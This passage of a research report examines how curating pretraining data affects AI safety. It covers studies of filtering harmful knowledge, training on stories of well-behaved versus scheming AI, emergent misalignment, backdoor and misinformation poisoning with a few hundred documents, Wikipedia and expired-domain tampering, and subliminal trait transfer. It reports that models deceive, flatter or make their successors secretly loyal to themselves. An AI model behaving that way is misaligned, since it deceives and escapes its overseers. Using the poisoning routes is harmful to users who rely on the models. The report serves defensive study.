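Inserting a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining also reduced the success rate, to about 8%. Adding the tags only during post-training left it at about 30%.

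O'Brien and colleagues tested the same models with other attacks and found that the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones. They speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

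A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more of the other questions. But the model trained without medical documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

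Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is much easier than recognising toxicity, which depends on how someone uses familiar words. The filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model must make distinctions of that kind if a developer wants it to explain how vaccines work but not how to make a virus spread faster.

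### What models read about AI

A model might also pick up bad dispositions from stories and articles about AI. If most of the AI systems described in its training data lie or resist shutdown, it may learn that AI assistants behave this way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with models of 6.9 billion parameters.

The researchers trained four versions on 550 billion tokens each. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the text in the main stage of training and 7.9% in the final stage, which they replaced by repeating other pages. The last two versions used ordinary web text plus machine-written documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the total.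 The AI systems in these documents behaved well in one version and badly in the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one aligned with the developers' wishes and one not. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The researchers drew some questions from articles and others from textbooks. They had machine-written documents covering situations like those in the article questions but none for the textbook questions, so the textbook questions test whether what the models learned carried over to new situations.

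| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions (%) | Misaligned choices, textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. The good examples worked almost equally well on both sets of questions, while the bad examples had no effect on the textbook questions.

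Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about such decisions. Tice and colleagues compare this to the findings on toxic text, where models also benefited from some exposure to what they were supposed to avoid.

A model guessing at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the 45% rate for the model trained on ordinary web text could reflect little more than guessing. That rate also doesn't mean the model would misbehave in 45% of real situations. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task, where nobody lists the options and deception might help the model succeed. The models were too weak for more realistic tests, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per version.

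### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, with more than two million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still made the misaligned choice on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with good examples, which also did better than the filtered model.

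The comparison is somewhat unfair to post-training, because the safety examples used in post-training were mostly about toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have closed more of the gap.

Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of the behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. But adding the same kind of documents late in pretraining could leave a model more misaligned even after post-training.

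The documents about well-behaved AI worked well when added late. The researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from these documents. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout. A developer could therefore try this method without repeating all of pretraining.

Filtering out text about AI lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 48%. Adding good examples throughout lowered it to 45%, and adding them late lowered it to 47%. The largest drops were in elementary science and practical common sense. The average drops are small, and some of these differences could be chance because there was only one run per version.

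### Finding harmful examples before fine-tuning

A model can also acquire bad dispositions after pretraining. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not prevent this.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied which training examples cause the most damage. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. They then estimated each example's influence and retrained the model without some of the examples.

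Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that a standard classifier rated most harmful did not change the rate significantly. The most influential examples also varied from one model to another, so no single list of them would work for every model.

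Training on only 5% of the examples, about 300, produced roughly the full effect. A filter that caught 95% of them could still leave enough to produce it, although harmless examples in the same dataset might dilute the effect.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the harm a dataset would do to a model before any fine-tuning. They collected more than 5,000 cases in which a forecaster had to estimate whether a dataset would make a model worse in a particular way, such as by making it more deceptive. Reading the data often isn't enough to tell, partly because harmless-looking text can carry hidden signals.

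Leading models did poorly when simply asked, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. The researchers' own system, which combined a language model's reading of the dataset with three other signals, including how often each failure had appeared in earlier cases, scored 0.80.

They then used the system to filter 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations that had already passed OpenAI's checks. On multiple-choice tests, all four models they fine-tuned on the remaining conversations showed less added misalignment than with no filtering. But deleting the same number of conversations at random sometimes worked as well. They tested one model in longer, open-ended conversations and found no clear benefit from filtering. This difference between the two kinds of test is also a reason for caution about Tice and colleagues' results, which rest on multiple-choice questions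 alone.

### What a trusted-source list would change

These experiments filtered documents or words by subject or harmfulness, not by publisher, so none of them tested a list of trusted sources. The difference could be serious for dangerous knowledge, because some of the text most useful to an attacker appears in respected journals. Rathi and Radford used biomedical papers from a vetted corpus, the Common Pile, to restore medical knowledge in their filtered models. A developer worried about biological weapons would need to filter trusted sources by subject as well.

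An allowlist would exclude 4chan and most similar forums, which should make a model less toxic before post-training. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the model might also be harder to correct. But histories, court records and research on hate speech also quote abusive language, usually with an explanation of the harm. This makes them more like the rewritten pages that helped in Maini and colleagues' experiments than like raw forum posts. Nobody has tested whether a typical list of trusted sources contains enough of this material to teach a model to recognise abuse.

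The effect on bad dispositions is harder to predict. Newspapers, novels and scientific papers all describe AI systems that deceive people or escape control, so an allowlist that included them would keep much of the text that Tice and colleagues' filter removed. A developer could still add documents about well-behaved AI near the end of pretraining, but would have to decide whether machine-written stories belong in a corpus of trusted sources.

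## Errors and manipulation inside trusted sources

A curator approves a source based on its past record, which doesn't guarantee that what it publishes later, or what outsiders add to it, will be reliable. Approved sources can contain planted text, uncorrected mistakes, and passages written by a language model.

### Fewer places to attack, more influence for each

A shorter list of sources gives an attacker fewer places to plant text, but each source makes up a larger share of the training data. Suppose a publisher supplies 10 billion tokens. That is 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus from the open web, but 1% of a one-trillion-token corpus of approved sources. If the developer repeats the smaller corpus until training reaches 10 trillion tokens, the model trains on each of the publisher's pages ten times.

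The effect of an ordinary mistake depends largely on whether other sources contradict it. If 20 approved sources give the date of a treaty and one gets it wrong, the model is still trained on the right date 95% of the time. If the only approved source that covers the treaty gets the date wrong, the model learns the wrong date.

### Tampering with well-known collections

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that outsiders could have altered widely used training collections, including Wikipedia, by changing pages after someone checked them and before a developer copied them.

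Many image collections are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures. If an address has changed hands, the developer may receive something the curators never saw. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that control of 0.01% of the pictures in either of two large collections would have cost $60. A list of approved websites has the same weakness when a publisher closes and someone else takes over its address.

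Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train AI models on periodic snapshots, and each snapshot preserves any bad edit that was live when it was taken.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers and proposed defences. A maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of each file so that developers can detect changes, though the check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as a resized picture. Six of the ten picture collections in the study adopted such checks. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them. They also searched two picture collections for signs of a real attack and found none.

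### A nearly constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much planted text it takes to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger.

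One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the dilution.

Planted text would make up a larger share of a small curated corpus, but that alone therefore does not make the corpus much easier to backdoor. The curator's main task is to keep out a few hundred bad documents, which should be easy for an archive of court judgments and harder for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. About 0.003% of English Wikipedia is 250 articles, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

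Repetition might reduce the number of planted documents needed. If a developer repeats an approved corpus 24 times, as in the earlier example, 11 planted documents would appear 264 times. Souly and colleagues did not test whether repeated copies work as well as different documents.

Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Later results are mixed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes models trained on planted passages that favoured one company over a rival. After clean post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*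 (2026) reports planted behaviour that survived clean post-training. The defences it proposes include preferring trusted sources and screening the corpus.

False claims can do damage without any trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile and found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. Standard medical tests missed the damage, but checking the models' answers against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

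### Bias in text that never mentions its target

Curators can miss a problem even after reading every document. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless-looking text can pass on prejudice against a group it never mentions. They weakened a model's safety training, told it to assume a stereotype, for example that Muslims are dangerous, and had it write stories and code in response to ordinary requests. They then deleted any output that mentioned the group, used a language model to remove indirect references, and fine-tuned other models on the rest.

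They measured prejudice with questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, such as who planted a bomb. The correct response is "unknown". The score is

raw bias × (1 − accuracy) × 100

where raw bias measures how strongly the model favours the stereotyped answer. A model with a raw bias of 0.5 that correctly answers "unknown" 60% of the time scores 20. The table gives the increase in this score after fine-tuning. The averages cover four stereotypes, about Muslims, poor people, Black people and men.

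| Model | Stories, average | Stories, Muslims only | Code, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 46.3 | 15.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.5 | 35.4 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 16.4 | 26.8 | 5.5 |

Most of these figures are the highest that each model reached during training, so they exaggerate the typical effect. But the bias was specific to Muslims. After three passes over the stories, Llama's score for Muslims had risen by 31.7, while its average score for other religious groups had fallen by 3.0. Training on mathematics problems had almost no effect, probably because fixed answers leave little room for a hidden signal.

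The effect also required unusual conditions. When a model with intact safety training wrote the stories, the scores fell slightly. Stories by a model from a different family raised Mistral's average score by 6.6, compared with 19.3 for stories by a model from its own family, and lowered OLMo's by 2.7. A newspaper that uses AI to help write articles is therefore unlikely to cause this effect by accident. The risk is greater for a developer who fine-tunes a model on machine-written text from an unknown supplier.

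### Traits passed through model-written data

Cho and colleagues built on a 2025 discovery called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, a model told to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed the same preference.

Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that this effect was fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation. In one test, a model trained on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instruction matched the one used in training. With no instruction, the figure was 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before training.

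Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found that the effect can be stronger than the usual method suggests. When they changed which parts of the second model they trained, the effect appeared in models that had shown no sign of it. They also filtered an existing collection of better and worse answers, keeping only the examples that fitted a hidden instruction. Models trained on this selection flattered users or behaved in misaligned ways. A curator can therefore pass on a trait just by choosing examples, without writing any. These experiments all involved fine-tuning, so they don't show that the same happens in pretraining on a huge mixed corpus.

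Reading documents one at a time misses these signals because each document contributes so little. Cho and colleagues gave every example a weight:

w = log P(text, given the request and the stereotype) − log P(text, given the request alone)

Ordinary text can have a weight slightly above or below zero by chance. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and a hidden stereotype raises their average by 0.05. Nobody could detect that shift in one story, but the average of 10,000 stories has a standard error of 0.01, one-fifth of the shift.

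A test based on these averages flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype. The tester must also know which bias to look for and have a suitable model for comparison. Hu and colleagues instead search for an instruction that would make the whole dataset more probable, so they don't need to guess the trait. They recovered an instruction with the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on the number sequences.

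### Retracted papers

Almost any list of trusted sources would include scientific journals, but journals sometimes retract papers. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports a median delay of more than two years before retraction. Other researchers cited 462 of 515 retracted papers after their retraction. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports that 47.2% of citations to retracted nursing papers came at least a year after retraction.

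Misconduct caused 81% of the retractions in the tumour study, which means that many of these papers contained deception that editors and reviewers had missed. A corpus built before a paper's retraction includes the paper without a warning, and the later notice doesn't change a model already trained on that paper.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of these articles as not retracted. In a test on 34,070 sound articles, they made only 28 false reports of retraction. Thelwall concludes that models can do little to distinguish retracted articles from sound ones unless they check online. But access to an online tool may not be enough, since Labenbacher and colleagues (2026) found that free AI tools could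 not reliably detect, exclude or flag retracted research.

### Circular citation and AI-written text

Trusted sources also copy errors from one another. A newspaper might take a wrong date from an encyclopedia, and an encyclopedia editor might then cite the newspaper as evidence for it. A model's training data would then include two approved sources that appear to agree on the date, although neither had checked it.

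The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has spread in a similar way. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* traces it to several journal articles. One investigator suspects that scanning software joined words from two neighbouring columns of a 1959 paper, and that an AI model later reproduced the phrase in text that other authors copied. The Conversation's *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025) calls it a "digital fossil" that AI systems now help preserve.

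In another case, researchers invented a disease called bixonimania. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", but several chatbots still described the disease as real. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published a paper that cited the preprints as genuine. Futurism reports that a journal issued a retraction after *Nature* asked about such references.

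AI-written text now reaches many approved outlets. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) looked for 12 words and phrases that language models tend to overuse. At least one of them appeared in the title or abstract of 8.1% of papers published in 2024 and 15.8% of retracted ones. People use these words too, and many authors use AI legitimately to translate their work, so the difference doesn't show that AI made the papers worse.

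Newspapers have also printed AI errors. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that a freelance writer had compiled using AI. The list included invented books attributed to real authors. Among encyclopedias, the problem is most serious in small Wikipedias with many uncorrected machine translations.

### Named editors and corrections

The best defence of trusted sources is that someone is responsible for correcting them, which is rarely true of anonymous web pages. Wikipedia's editors reverse vandalism, and journals publish retractions. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* reports more than 10,000 retractions in 2023, including over 8,000 by the publisher Hindawi.

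Developers can also apply corrections to a curated corpus more easily. If the corpus records each paper's identifier, a developer can check for retractions before every training run and remove the affected papers. An ordinary crawl may include copies of a retracted paper from other sites that don't show the retraction notice. Knowing where each document came from also helps after an attack, because the developer can find everything from the compromised source.

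But corrections are often late or missing. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on PubPeer, a site for criticising research. Only 21.5% of them had received corrections. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* warns that journals have retracted only a fraction of the papers they should. Editors may also not want to correct a deliberate distortion, as when newspapers print articles scripted by a government.

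### Comparing vetted and open corpora

No study appears to have directly compared rates of error or tampering in vetted and open corpora. Alber and colleagues divided the parts of the Pile into "stable" and "vulnerable" collections, according to how easily someone could add misinformation. They classed PubMed medical papers, court opinions and Wikipedia as stable, and Common Crawl and the code-sharing site GitHub as vulnerable. These labels are based on judgements about moderation rather than measured rates of error or tampering. Books3, a collection taken from a file-sharing site, counts as stable because users voted on one another's uploads. Old books from Project Gutenberg also count as stable. Nobody can now rewrite them at the source, but they may contain outdated medicine.

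*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines how attackers could plant text in training data through web comments. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of Common Crawl pages. About 72% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three gives 0.13% of documents that an attacker could reach through comments, about twice Wikipedia's share of documents in the Dolma 3 corpus (0.067%).

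The open web therefore has more text at risk in total, but a Wikipedia-only corpus could have a higher *proportion* at risk, given the 6.5% estimate from Carlini's team. The two figures come from different methods, and comments are only one way to plant text on the web. Neither measures how often anyone has actually planted text.

Researchers could compare error rates by having experts check random factual statements on the same topics from both kinds of corpus, without knowing which corpus each came from. Mohri and colleagues briefly checked exam facts, but only in Common Crawl. Tampering would be harder to count, because the most successful attacks leave text that looks ordinary.
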